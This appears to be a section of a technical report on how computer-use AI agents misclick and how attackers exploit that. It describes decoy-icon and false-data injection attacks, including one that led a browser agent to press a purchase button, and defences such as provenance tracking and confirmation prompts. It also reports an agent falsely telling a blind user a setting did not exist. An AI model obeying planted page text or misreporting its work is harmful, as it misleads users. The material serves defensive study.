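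*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes trusted data, which the agent or its tools produce, from untrusted data, which outsiders can write. An element's identifier is trusted, while a product review is untrusted. The executor clicks whatever element the model's chosen identifier refers to, so an outsider who can influence that choice can influence the click.

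This makes the map a security boundary, where data from a less trusted source reaches a component with more power. Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) makes the same point about agents' tools in general, since each tool moves data between trust zones. Zenity Labs' *Claude in Chrome*, an analysis of Anthropic's browser extension, treats each of the extension's components as a separate trust boundary, including the scripts that read pages and perform clicks.

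### Decoys on the screen

Yang, Jin and colleagues (*Are GUI Agents Focused Enough?*, 2026) added harmless-looking icons to screenshots to draw clicks away from the right element. A language model proposed each icon and its position. The icon could not cover the target or look too much like it. They started with 885 screenshots on which two specialist models had clicked correctly, and excluded any that the tested model got wrong without the extra icons.

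The attacker in this experiment could put icons almost anywhere and knew both the user's instruction and the correct target. Someone who buys an advertising slot controls much less. The attack works when a model treats an icon that looks right for the task as part of the program.

Yang and colleagues recorded how often a model missed its target and how often it clicked a planted icon. The table shows three of the 19 models, with icons designed to fool UI-TARS-1.5-7B:

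| Model | Missed with random icons | Missed with designed icons | Clicked a designed icon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.2% | 22.2% | 15.3% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 7.6% | 33.0% | 23.7% |
| GUI-Owl-7B | 23.4% | 51.7% | 23.3% |

The models almost never clicked the random icons, even when the clutter made them miss the correct target. Designed icons let the attacker influence where the models clicked. After the first success on a screenshot, UI-TARS clicked a designed icon in 22.7% of later attempts, compared with 0.75% for random icons.

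These rates overstate what an attacker could do with a single try. An attack counted as successful if any of up to 15 attempts worked, and the best icons from each round stayed on the screen for the next. Claude's rate was 7.0% after the first three attempts and 22.2% after all 15. If the attempts had been independent and equally likely to work, the 22.2% would mean about 1.7% per attempt. But icons designed against one model also worked on others, so an attacker could prepare without access to the victim's agent.

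The experiment used still images, so clicks had no consequences. On a real page, a decoy would usually lead the agent to something the attacker had put there, whereas false entries in the map can lead it to the site's own buttons.

### Page text that the model takes for part of the map

For this attack, Choi and colleagues needed only to know what the agent's map looked like and to post ordinary text on a page the agent would read. They put text in a product review that the model read as another element in the map, with an identifier that belonged to a different, real element. The page's code and the executor's table of identifiers were still correct, but the model could no longer match each description to the right identifier.

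In the invoice window, a supplier's text might cause the model to misidentify e7 as a button for showing more invoices. The agent, while still following the user's instructions, would then output a click on e7, and the executor would delete the April invoice.

The researchers made three real agents click the wrong element: Claude in Chrome, Google's coding agent Antigravity, which can also browse the web, and the open-source Nanobrowser. In the Claude test, the user asked for a summary of the reviews on a shopping page. The agent tried to expand a review but pressed the purchase button instead. It asked for permission before clicking, but the request named only the website, so the user couldn't tell which button it was about to press. Antigravity's map also contained coordinates, which the researchers could falsify.

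The attack failed against ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser, because Atlas uses random identifiers that an attacker can't easily predict.

This differs from the better-known form of prompt injection, in which a model mistakes a stranger's text for an instruction. Let $M$ be the model, $I$ its instructions, $T$ the trusted data and $U$ the untrusted data. The attacker adds text $A$ to $U$. If a planted instruction works, the model behaves almost as if $A$ were part of its instructions:

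$$M(I, T, U + A) \approx M(I + A, T, U)$$

If false data works, it behaves almost as if $A$ were part of the trusted data:

$$M(I, T, U + A) \approx M(I, T + A, U)$$

Choi and colleagues also tested six models without an agent attached. Each model read a made-up web page and had to give the identifier of a particular button. The attack succeeded if the model gave the attacker's answer.

| Model | Correct without an attack | Misled by the attack |
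|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 97.8% | 100% |
| GPT-5-mini | 97.8% | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97.8% | 93.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 33.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.8% | 33.3% |

All the attack rates are multiples of one fifteenth, so each model may have faced as few as 15 attacks. The test is therefore better evidence that all six models are vulnerable than of how they rank. False text that imitated the map's format inexactly still misled GPT-5.2 in 20.0% to 53.3% of cases.

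The researchers reported the attacks to the vendors before submitting the paper in July 2026. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI acknowledged the reports, but Nanobrowser had not replied. Related attacks had worked on two OpenAI products, its coding agent and ChatGPT's email tool. Forkast, a trade publication, reported that the flaws had no CVE numbers, which identify software vulnerabilities in a public catalogue. According to Choi's post *Agent Data Injection*, the wrong-click attack still worked with Claude Opus 4.8. No vendor appears to have announced a fix for the wrong-click attack, and no published test seems to cover newer models.

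### Why average accuracy says little about an attack

GPT-5.2 gave the right identifier 97.8% of the time on pages without misleading labels, but every attack misled it, so a model that is very accurate on ordinary screens can still be easy to deceive.

An agent that accidentally confuses similar elements may press something harmless, whereas an attacker can aim at the costliest button on the page. Let $e$ be the chance of an accidental wrong click, $p_j$ the share of those clicks that land on element $j$, and $c_j$ the cost of pressing it. If an attack succeeds with probability $a$, the expected costs are

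$$H_{\text{accident}} = e \sum_j p_j c_j \qquad\qquad H_{\text{attack}} = a \max_j c_j$$

Suppose a page has 50 elements, one of which places a $200 order while the rest are harmless. If the agent makes one wrong click in 100, and wrong clicks are spread evenly over the page, the expected cost is 4 cents per click. If an attack on the order button works one time in three, the expected cost is about $67 per visit to a page containing the attack. Making the agent ten times as accurate on ordinary pages would reduce the first cost to 0.4 cents but might not change the second.

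These numbers are made up, and the overall risk also depends on how many pages contain an attack. With one click per visit, the two costs would be equal if about one visit in 1,700 involved an attack. The experiments with decoys and false data did not measure how common such attacks are on real websites.

A false review can also mislead every agent that reads the page, so the resulting errors would not be spread randomly across users the way accidental misclicks might be.

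### Why filters for malicious instructions miss false data

Many defences look for text that tells the agent to do something. Anthropic's account of how it protects its browser agent, for example, describes an email containing hidden instructions. A false map entry can simply describe a button, without containing any instruction.

Choi and colleagues compared planted instructions with false data using AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks involving email, banking, travel and office work. With no added defence, 0.2% of 935 planted instructions succeeded against an agent using GPT-5.2, compared with 49.1% of 108 false-data attacks. Meta's Prompt Guard 2, which scans incoming text for malicious instructions, flagged 326 of the planted instructions and none of the false data.

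Another type of filter checks whether the agent's actions fit the user's request. The one tested allowed 94 of the 108 attacks and sent the other 14 to a person for review, but it gave the right reason for only one of the 14. False data is hard for such a filter to catch because the action seems reasonable. For example, someone summarising reviews might click a button to read more of them. To catch this attack, the filter would have to check whether the identifier belonged to that button.

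The AgentDojo attacks falsified details such as an email's sender, so the rates may differ for interface maps. Planted icons are also hard for filters to catch, because a picture of a button contains nothing malicious to detect.

### Adding an accessibility tree to the screenshot

Giving an agent an accessibility tree as well as a screenshot may help it resist planted instructions. In *RedTeamCUA*, Liao, Jones and colleagues (2025) built 864 tests in which forum posts, chat messages or shared files contained instructions for the agent to do something harmful, such as deleting a file. They counted an attack as successful if it worked in at least one of three runs.

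| Agent | Screenshot only | Screenshot and tree |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 66.2% | 54.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 41.4% | 33.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 39.3% | 33.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, computer-use version | 31.2% | 16.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, computer-use version | 42.9% | 38.7% |
| Operator without safety checks | 30.9% | 20.7% |
| Operator | 7.6% | 8.5% |

Attack success fell for six of the seven agents when they had the tree. Liao and colleagues suggest that planted instructions are easier to recognise in text. However, agents with the tree also completed fewer of the users' own tasks, and Operator's success rate on these fell from 76.8% to 60.6%. An agent that gets less done will also complete fewer attacks, but this can't be the whole explanation, because all seven agents also attempted the harmful task less often.

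Separate tests of detectors gave mixed results on whether text helps. GPT-4.1 spotted more of the 50 planted instructions from the tree (28%) than from the screenshot (2%), but GPT-4o spotted more from the screenshot (30%) than from the tree (8%).

Liao and colleagues caution that accessibility trees are not always available. A tree also gives an attacker more text to imitate. Using a tree could make an agent less likely to follow a planted instruction but more likely to rely on a false entry, and RedTeamCUA didn't test the second possibility.

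Newer models are better at spotting planted instructions but also better at carrying them out. In 50 tests chosen because the attacks had often worked, Claude Opus 4.6 detected the instruction in 25 and carried it out in the other 25. Claude Opus 4.5 detected it in three and carried it out in 38 of the 46 tests counted.

### Keeping trusted and untrusted fields apart

Random identifiers, as in Atlas, are an easy way to make false entries harder to write. In Choi and colleagues' test on web pages, they reduced attack success to zero for all six models when the attacker didn't know the right identifier, and didn't reduce accuracy on benign pages. The defence works only while the identifiers stay secret, since attack success was between 60% and 100% when the attacker knew the right one.

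Removing brackets, quotation marks and similar characters from untrusted text also blocked most attacks. But legitimate text also uses those characters, such as in web addresses and file paths, and accuracy on legitimate pages fell to between 67.2% and 80.6%.

A more thorough method is to track where each piece of data came from. The program marks the review as untrusted and keeps that mark on anything the model derives from it. A rule can then block a click if the identifier came from a review. Choi and colleagues tested this method with a system called CaMeL. They also tested Progent, which enforces rules about what an agent may do. The table shows the results on AgentDojo:

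| Defence | False-data attacks that worked | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 49.1% | 86.5% |
| Random identifiers in field names | 28.7% | 83.3% |
| Progent | 22.2% | 81.4% |
| CaMeL, strict version | 0% | 36.5% |

Random identifiers were less effective here because some attacks added a false item to a list that the agent processed as a whole. For example, if an agent adds up every transaction in an account, a false transaction changes the total even when it has the wrong identifier.

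A less strict version of CaMeL let 23.1% of the attacks through because a bug removed the untrusted mark when a model extracted a value from the text. The strict version stopped every attack, but the agent completed fewer than half as many ordinary tasks. The loss could be worse on the web, where an agent has to read long pages that mix the site's own controls with text from strangers. Applying the strict rules only to risky actions, such as purchases and deletions, might keep the agent more useful, but Choi and colleagues didn't test this.

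## Checks before and after an action

An agent can check its work when it reads the map, when it chooses an element, just before the executor clicks, and after the screen responds. MalvaGuard's results suggest that many developers leave these checks out. Each check catches some faults and misses others, and most take time or interrupt the user.

### Comparing the map with the pixels

A program can test a label before the agent relies on it. It crops a button out of the screenshot, has a model describe the crop, and compares the description with the label in the accessibility tree. If the labels in the April row are swapped, the tree labels e7 "Download" but the crop shows a bin. The mismatch gives the agent a reason to look more closely, though it doesn't reveal which source is wrong.

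Comparing two sources helps only if they make different mistakes. Suppose the tree mislabels 5% of icon-only buttons (a made-up rate) and the captioner misdescribes 24%, as Screen2AX's did when GPT-4 judged it. If the errors are independent, both sources are wrong for 0.05 × 0.24 = 1.2% of buttons, so the comparison exposes at least three quarters of the tree's errors. If the captioner fails on every button the tree mislabels, the comparison may expose none of them.

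Errors in an action and in its check often have the same cause. GUI-Lens has the model check its own click, so a model that mistakes a bin icon for a download icon may repeat the mistake when it checks. A parser's map and the agent's own view also come from the same screenshot, so neither shows what a pop-up is covering.

The comparison also raises false alarms. At the rates above, exactly one source is wrong for 26.6% of buttons, and in 86% of those cases it is the captioner. An agent that stopped at every mismatch would get little done. It makes more sense to check only the button the agent is about to press, or only buttons that could do damage.

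An agent can use both the accessibility tree and screenshots without checking one against the other. Vardanyan's browser agent works mainly from the tree and requests a screenshot when the tree seems insufficient. It completed 45 of 53 challenges in WebGames, a set of browser tests, so the design works well for finding things that the tree leaves out. But a tree with a plausible wrong label doesn't look insufficient, so the agent has no reason to request the screenshot that would expose the mistake.

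A map can show which labels are guesses. Adding a word such as "generated" to the lines that a vision model writes would take a few tokens, and the agent could then see which labels to doubt. This applies the idea of separating trusted from untrusted fields to accuracy instead of security. The mark wouldn't help with a developer's mistake, which would still look like a reliable label.

An abstract listed by OpenTrain, a site that catalogues AI research, describes a guard that checks both the picture of the click target and the agent's stated reason for clicking. The picture reveals a click on the wrong control, while the stated reason can reveal a harmful plan that uses a harmless-looking control. Using both checks worked better than using either alone, as expected when two checks fail in different ways.

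### Confidence and calibration

Once the agent has chosen a target, it can estimate the chance that the click is right and decline to click if that chance is too low. It might then zoom in, pass the choice to a stronger model or ask the user.

A model's confidence is calibrated if it matches how often the model is right. Of all the clicks to which a calibrated model gives 90% confidence, 90% hit their targets. To measure the mismatch, researchers sort predictions into bins by confidence and average the gaps, which gives the expected calibration error:

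$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b\bigr|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of predictions in bin $b$, $N$ is the total number, $\text{acc}_b$ is the share of the bin's predictions that are right, and $\text{conf}_b$ is their average confidence. If a model gives 90% confidence to each of 100 clicks and 50 of them hit their targets, the error is 0.40.

In *Enhancing Trustworthy GUI Grounding via Self-Critiqued Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2025) asked three open models to state their confidence on ScreenSpot-Pro. The calibration errors were 0.48, 0.59 and 0.63, almost entirely because the models were overconfident.

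HyperClick is a model trained to output a confidence with every click. Training rewarded it for hitting the target and for giving a confidence close to a score computed from the target's true bounding box. The calibration error fell to 0.249, and accuracy on ScreenSpot-Pro was 48.2%. A version rewarded only for its confidence learned to click in the wrong place and report zero confidence. It was almost perfectly calibrated, but its accuracy on an easier benchmark was 2.1%, so a calibration score means little without the accuracy beside it.

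HyperClick's confidence is also not quite a probability. The training score is 1 at the centre of the box, falls towards the edges and is 0 outside. For the 24-pixel Download button, a click 6 pixels to the right of the centre gets about 0.61 and a click just inside the right edge gets about 0.14, although both download the invoice. Zhang, Fu and colleagues say the score is meant for ranking clicks and declining the doubtful ones. A developer who needs the chance of an error has to convert the score first, using clicks with known outcomes.

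### Which confidence signals work

To decide which clicks to decline, an agent needs an uncertainty score that is usually higher for wrong clicks than for right ones. The usual measure of how well a score separates the two is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong click scores higher than a randomly chosen right one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Computer-Use Agents*, compared 27 ways of scoring uncertainty on four open models and four grounding benchmarks. The most dependable methods read the model's internal activity. Providers of closed models don't expose this, so only eight of the methods could run on GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The table shows the AUROC for two of these eight, one based on how well repeated clicks agree and the other on the model's stated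 confidence.

| Model | ScreenSpot-Pro, agreement | ScreenSpot-Pro, stated | OSWorld-G, agreement | OSWorld-G, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.88 |

On ordinary desktop screens, Gemini's stated confidence distinguished right from wrong clicks well, while Claude's did no better than chance. Part of Gemini's advantage may come from the test set-up, in which it hit only 44.7% of the targets on ScreenSpot-V2, an easy benchmark on which a small open model hit 88.3%. If a systematic fault, such as a coordinate mismatch, caused many of its misses, those errors may have been unusually easy to spot.

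The best method for one model was also a poor guide to the best method for another. The rankings of the eight methods on an open model had an average correlation of only 0.08 with their rankings on the closed models. A developer therefore has to test the methods on the model and the kind of software the agent will use, and test them again when either changes.

Kumar and colleagues also tried expressing uncertainty as a circle around the click, large enough to contain the target's centre 90% of the time. For the open models, a fixed circle needed a radius of 132 to 269 pixels on ScreenSpot-V2 and 833 to 1,547 pixels on ScreenSpot-Pro. The centres of the four invoice buttons are all within 57 pixels of each other, so even the smallest of these circles would contain all four. The agent could use the circle to detect that a Delete button is within range, but it could get the same information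 from the map.

### Fewer errors or more clicks

An agent that declines more clicks makes fewer mistakes but also gets less done. Let $u_i$ be the uncertainty of click $i$, and suppose the agent accepts a click only if $u_i$ is at most a threshold $\tau$. Coverage is the share of clicks that it accepts, and the error rate that matters is the one among accepted clicks:

$$\text{coverage}(\tau) = \frac{|\{i : u_i \le \tau\}|}{N} \qquad \text{error}(\tau) = \frac{|\{i : u_i \le \tau,\ i \text{ wrong}\}|}{|\{i : u_i \le \tau\}|}$$

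Suppose 10 of an agent's 100 proposed clicks are wrong. If the agent declines the 20 most doubtful and these include 6 of the wrong ones, the remaining 80 have an error rate of 5%. If it declines 40, including 8 of the wrong ones, the error rate falls to 3.3%, but the agent needs help with 40 of the 100 clicks.

Wang, Fan and Wang (2026), in *SafeGround*, choose the threshold so that the error rate stays below a limit set by the user. Their method has the model answer each instruction ten times and groups the resulting points into regions of the screen. It then combines three measures of how scattered the points are. The measure with the most weight is

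$$U = 1 - \sum_{m} p_m^2$$

where $p_m$ is the share of the total score that belongs to region $m$. If all ten clicks land on April's Download button, $U$ is 0. If six land on Download and four on Delete, and the two regions are the same size, it is 0.48.

SafeGround then uses a set of screens with known answers to find the loosest threshold that keeps the error rate below the limit with 95% confidence. On ScreenSpot-Pro, the actual error rates stayed below the limits, but the lowest limit tested was 34%, so a third of the accepted clicks could be wrong. For one of the six models, no limit below 46% was achievable. The models were small and hit only 41% to 52% of the targets, and some of their wrong clicks looked as certain as the right ones.

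An agent can pass doubtful clicks to a second model instead of discarding them. When the small model Holo1.5-7B passed its doubtful clicks to Gemini 3 Pro, the pair hit 58.7% of the targets. Holo alone hit 52.4% and Gemini alone hit 53.3%, so the two models were failing on different screens. The method required ten answers for every click, plus the calls to Gemini.

A limit of 1% would be far harder to guarantee, even for a much better model. If all $n$ accepted clicks are correct, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is $1 - 0.05^{1/n}$, which drops below 1% only when $n$ reaches 299. Wang, Fan and Wang calibrated on about 316 screens, so a model would have needed to accept clicks on nearly all of them without a mistake.

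The guarantee also holds only while new screens resemble the ones in the test set. *How Many Pixels Is a Digit Worth?* (2026), which describes another confidence score for clicks, recommends monitoring each application and recalibrating when conditions change. It warns against treating such a score as proof that an agent is safe to deploy.

SafeGround also misses errors that a model makes consistently, because it measures uncertainty by how widely repeated clicks scatter. If a model always mistakes the bin icon for a download icon, every click will land on the bin and SafeGround will record no uncertainty. It will also miss the error when a planner confidently describes the wrong button. To catch these errors, the agent needs evidence from outside the model.

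### Looking again before the click

The screen can change in the several seconds between the screenshot and the click, so an executor should check the screen again just before it acts. The easiest check is whether the element's reference is still current. Vardanyan's agent, like Nexus, numbers its snapshots. It includes the number in each reference, such as `1:10` for element 10 in version 1, so the executor can reject outdated references.

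Jiang and colleagues instead have the browser record every relevant change to the page's content or layout while the model is thinking. If it records a change before the action is ready, the executor cancels the action and alerts the user. They tested this on 14 pages on which a popular sample agent from OpenAI had always acted on outdated information. With the check, the agent never did so in ten runs per page. Merely warning the model in its prompt that pages can change made no difference.

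The check added less than 0.05 seconds per action. It left a gap of about 0.13 seconds before the click, compared with roughly 10 seconds of planning. But the experiment counted harmful actions, not completed tasks, so an agent that cancels everything would also score perfectly. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that harmless changes, such as a new advertisement, can trigger the alert. Watching only the area around the target would avoid many of these interruptions, since most changes in the OSWorld recordings were outside that area, but it would miss a price change elsewhere on the page.

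Comparing screenshots works outside the browser too. Xu tested a check that compares the area around the target, the whole screen and the list of open windows, all in under 0.1 seconds. It caught almost none of the changes that altered what a click would do without changing any pixels.

A browser can also report which element is on top at a given point. Before clicking at (732, 160), the executor could check whether that element is e6, the one the agent chose. This would catch swapped boxes, wrongly scaled coordinates and transparent layers within the page, which comparing screenshots would not reveal. It wouldn't catch another program's window covering the page, such as UI-TARS-desktop's own status window.

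All these checks test whether the click will reach the element the agent chose. If the agent chose e7 because it is wrongly labeled "Download", they all pass, and the executor deletes the invoice.

### Testing for the expected result

After a click, the agent can compare what happened with what should have happened. *Don’t Act Blindly*, by Zhang, Xue and colleagues, presents VeriGUI, an agent that states the effect it expects from each action and checks for it before continuing. This should stop the agent from carrying on after a click that did nothing, or from repeating the click again and again.

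How much the check catches depends on how specific the expectation is. The table shows four possible outcomes of the attempt to download the April invoice, and what four tests would find:

| What the click did | Screen changed? | New file? | File is April's? | April still listed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Downloaded April | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Downloaded March | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Deleted April | yes | no | no | no |
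| Hit the gap between buttons | no | no | no | yes |

Checking whether the screen changed catches only the harmless miss. Checking for a new file also catches the deletion, but by then the invoice is gone, and the agent can only look for an undo button or a recycle bin. The March invoice passes both checks, so to catch that error the agent has to open the file or read a file name that includes the month.

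The agent must also base the result it expects on the user's request. If the map attaches March's Download button to the April row, an agent that expects "the file from the April row" may look at the March file and see nothing wrong, but it will notice the error if it expects an invoice dated April.

Some of these tests need no model. For example, a program can list the new files in a folder almost instantly. Judging a screenshot takes another model call, and Jiang and colleagues note that such judgements can vary from one run to the next. They put a single reasoning step at 5 to 15 seconds, so judging each of 30 steps separately would add 2.5 to 7.5 minutes to a task. Vardanyan's agent avoids the extra call by assessing the last action in the same output that requests the next one.

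Checking less often makes an agent much faster. Vardanyan's agent took 245 seconds to fill in a 28-field form one action at a time, and 105 seconds when it filled in several fields per call. This is a sensible risk for text fields, since the agent can review the whole form before submitting it. If a batch includes a delete or submit button, the agent can't review its work before the click takes effect.

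### When to ask the user

Since a test of the result comes too late for a deletion, the remaining safeguard is to ask first. Let $p$ be the chance that the click is wrong, $C$ the cost of a wrong click and $q$ the cost of interrupting the user. Acting without asking has an expected cost of $pC$. If the user always catches the mistake, asking costs $q$. So the agent should ask when

$$pC > q, \quad\text{or}\quad p > \frac{q}{C}$$

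If a wrong deletion is 100 times as bad for the user as being asked a question, the agent should ask whenever the chance of error exceeds 1%. GPT-6 Astra misses about 7% of its targets on ScreenSpot-Pro. If it were no more accurate on the user's software, it should ask before every deletion. If the program kept deleted invoices in a recycle bin, so that a mistake was only five times as bad as a question, the threshold would rise to 20% and the agent could usually delete without asking.

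The rule needs an accurate probability, which most of the confidence scores above don't provide. An agent with a calibration error of 0.25 can't tell a 1% risk from a 10% risk. A developer would do better to measure how often the agent errs on each kind of action and use that rate.

The chance of error also has to include clicks that aren't meant to delete anything. The agent in the invoice window thinks it is downloading a file, so a rule that applies only to planned deletions never triggers. With a bin icon 40 pixels away and labels of doubtful quality, the chance that this click deletes something could easily exceed 1%.

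Vardanyan proposes a guard in the executor that refuses to click anything whose label contains a word such as "delete", "refund" or "transfer" until the user confirms. Because the guard is ordinary code, a confused or manipulated model can't override it. But the guard works only if the label is correct. If the labels in the April row were swapped, it would stop the agent from clicking the real Download button and let the agent click the bin.

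The question put to the user can also repeat the agent's wrong label. If the agent mistakes a delete button for a download button and asks "Download the April invoice?", the user will say yes, and the click will delete the invoice. A useful question describes what the executor is about to press, using evidence that the agent didn't rely on, such as a picture of the button and the name of its row. Naming only the website, as Claude in Chrome did before it pressed the purchase button, isn't enough.

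### Users who approve without reading

So far the rule has assumed that the user catches every mistake. If the user catches only a share $d$, asking costs $q + p(1-d)C$, and the agent should ask when

$$p > \frac{q}{dC}$$

With a wrong deletion again costing 100 times as much as a question, the thresholds are:

| Share of mistakes the user catches | Ask when the chance of error exceeds |
|---|---|
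| 100% | 1% |
| 50% | 2% |
| 10% | 10% |
| 0% | never |

Asking too often can lower $d$. Vardanyan reports that people approve frequent permission requests out of habit, and that they may not understand what they are approving. This fits common experience with cookie banners, but it is an observation from running a product and isn't backed by figures. Few people would carefully read a question for each of the 87 or so clicks in a long OSWorld 2.0 task, but they are more likely to notice a single question before the payment.

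A person can also help before any single click is in doubt, as Plover's users do when they correct the agent's plan.

### Blind users and agents

An agent could help blind people use software that works badly with a screen reader, but they can't glance at the screen to check what the agent did. In *Are We There Yet?*, Kodandaram, Reddy and colleagues (2026) had eight blind people use an agent for three weeks on their own Windows computers. They gave commands through OLLA, an interface that works with a screen reader and lets the user follow and review the agent's actions. The participants issued 1,258 commands in 12 applications, most often Word, Excel, PowerPoint and OneNote.

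The agent ran on GPT-5, and the researchers later repeated every command with four other models. Each model received both a screenshot and a structured description of the controls.

| Model | Commands completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 52.5% |
| Claude Sonnet | 48.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Computer Use | 43.9% |
| UI-TARS | 39.8% |
| Qwen3-VL | 37.9% |

These models are from 2025, and newer ones would probably do better. The percentages may overstate how well the agents perform, because some participants kept banking, passwords and personal documents away from the agent, and some stopped trying kinds of tasks that had failed before.

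GPT-5 left another 34% of the commands partly done. Agents asked to change the font to Arial and the size to 14 sometimes changed only the font. An agent asked to save a document as a PDF chose the right format but never pressed the final Save button. A sighted user might notice either mistake at once, but a blind user may have to check the document or folder with a screen reader. A program could have caught both mistakes by checking each part of the request before the agent reported success.

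GPT-5 made grounding errors in 24.6% of its 597 unsuccessful attempts. It tried to act on something that the screen didn't support, such as a control with an invented name or coordinates that didn't match the intended element. Checking each name against the list of controls before clicking would catch invented names.

An agent can also mislead its user without pressing the wrong control. When asked to set custom margins in Word, the agent couldn't find the setting and reported that it didn't exist. The setting is in a dialog that opens from the margins menu. Someone who can see the menu might find it in a few seconds, but a blind user has more reason to believe the agent and give up. If the agent had accurately said that it couldn't find the setting, the user would have known it was worth looking further.

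In interviews, participants said they wanted the agent to explain its plans and check its assumptions, especially before actions that are hard to undo. One said, "I want it to ask me before clicking something important." Some also wanted help understanding a screen without handing the whole task over to the agent.

For these users, the usefulness of a confirmation depends on its wording. A screen reader reads out the question, and if the question repeats a wrong label, the user has no other way to know that the button is a bin. In the formula, $d$ is then close to zero, and asking achieves almost nothing. These users most need the question to be accurate, but they are also the users for whom developers are most likely to have left the label blank.

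### Avoiding the interface

Many programs offer a programming interface, or API, that lets other software send them commands directly. To avoid misclicks, an agent could send something like `download_invoice(month="2026-04")` instead of finding and clicking a 24-pixel arrow. Downloading and deleting have different names in the code, so a mislabelled icon doesn't affect the command.

This works only if the software's maker offers such an interface, it covers the task, and the user can give the agent access. AI Engineer's guide *Computer Use* describes operating the screen as a way to use software that has no suitable API. Much software is still in this category. For example, a company may let customers cancel an order on its website but offer them no command for doing so. Command lines can fill some of the gaps, and Zhou and colleagues' comparison of screen and text-command agents covers programs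 that can be operated both ways.

A direct command can still be wrong, because the agent may ask for March instead of April or misunderstand what the user wanted. But the reply can include the invoice's number and date, which makes the result easier to check than a screenshot. The user can also grant access that allows reading and downloading but not deleting. If the software enforces that limit, the agent can't delete the April invoice through the API, even if it has mislabeled the buttons.
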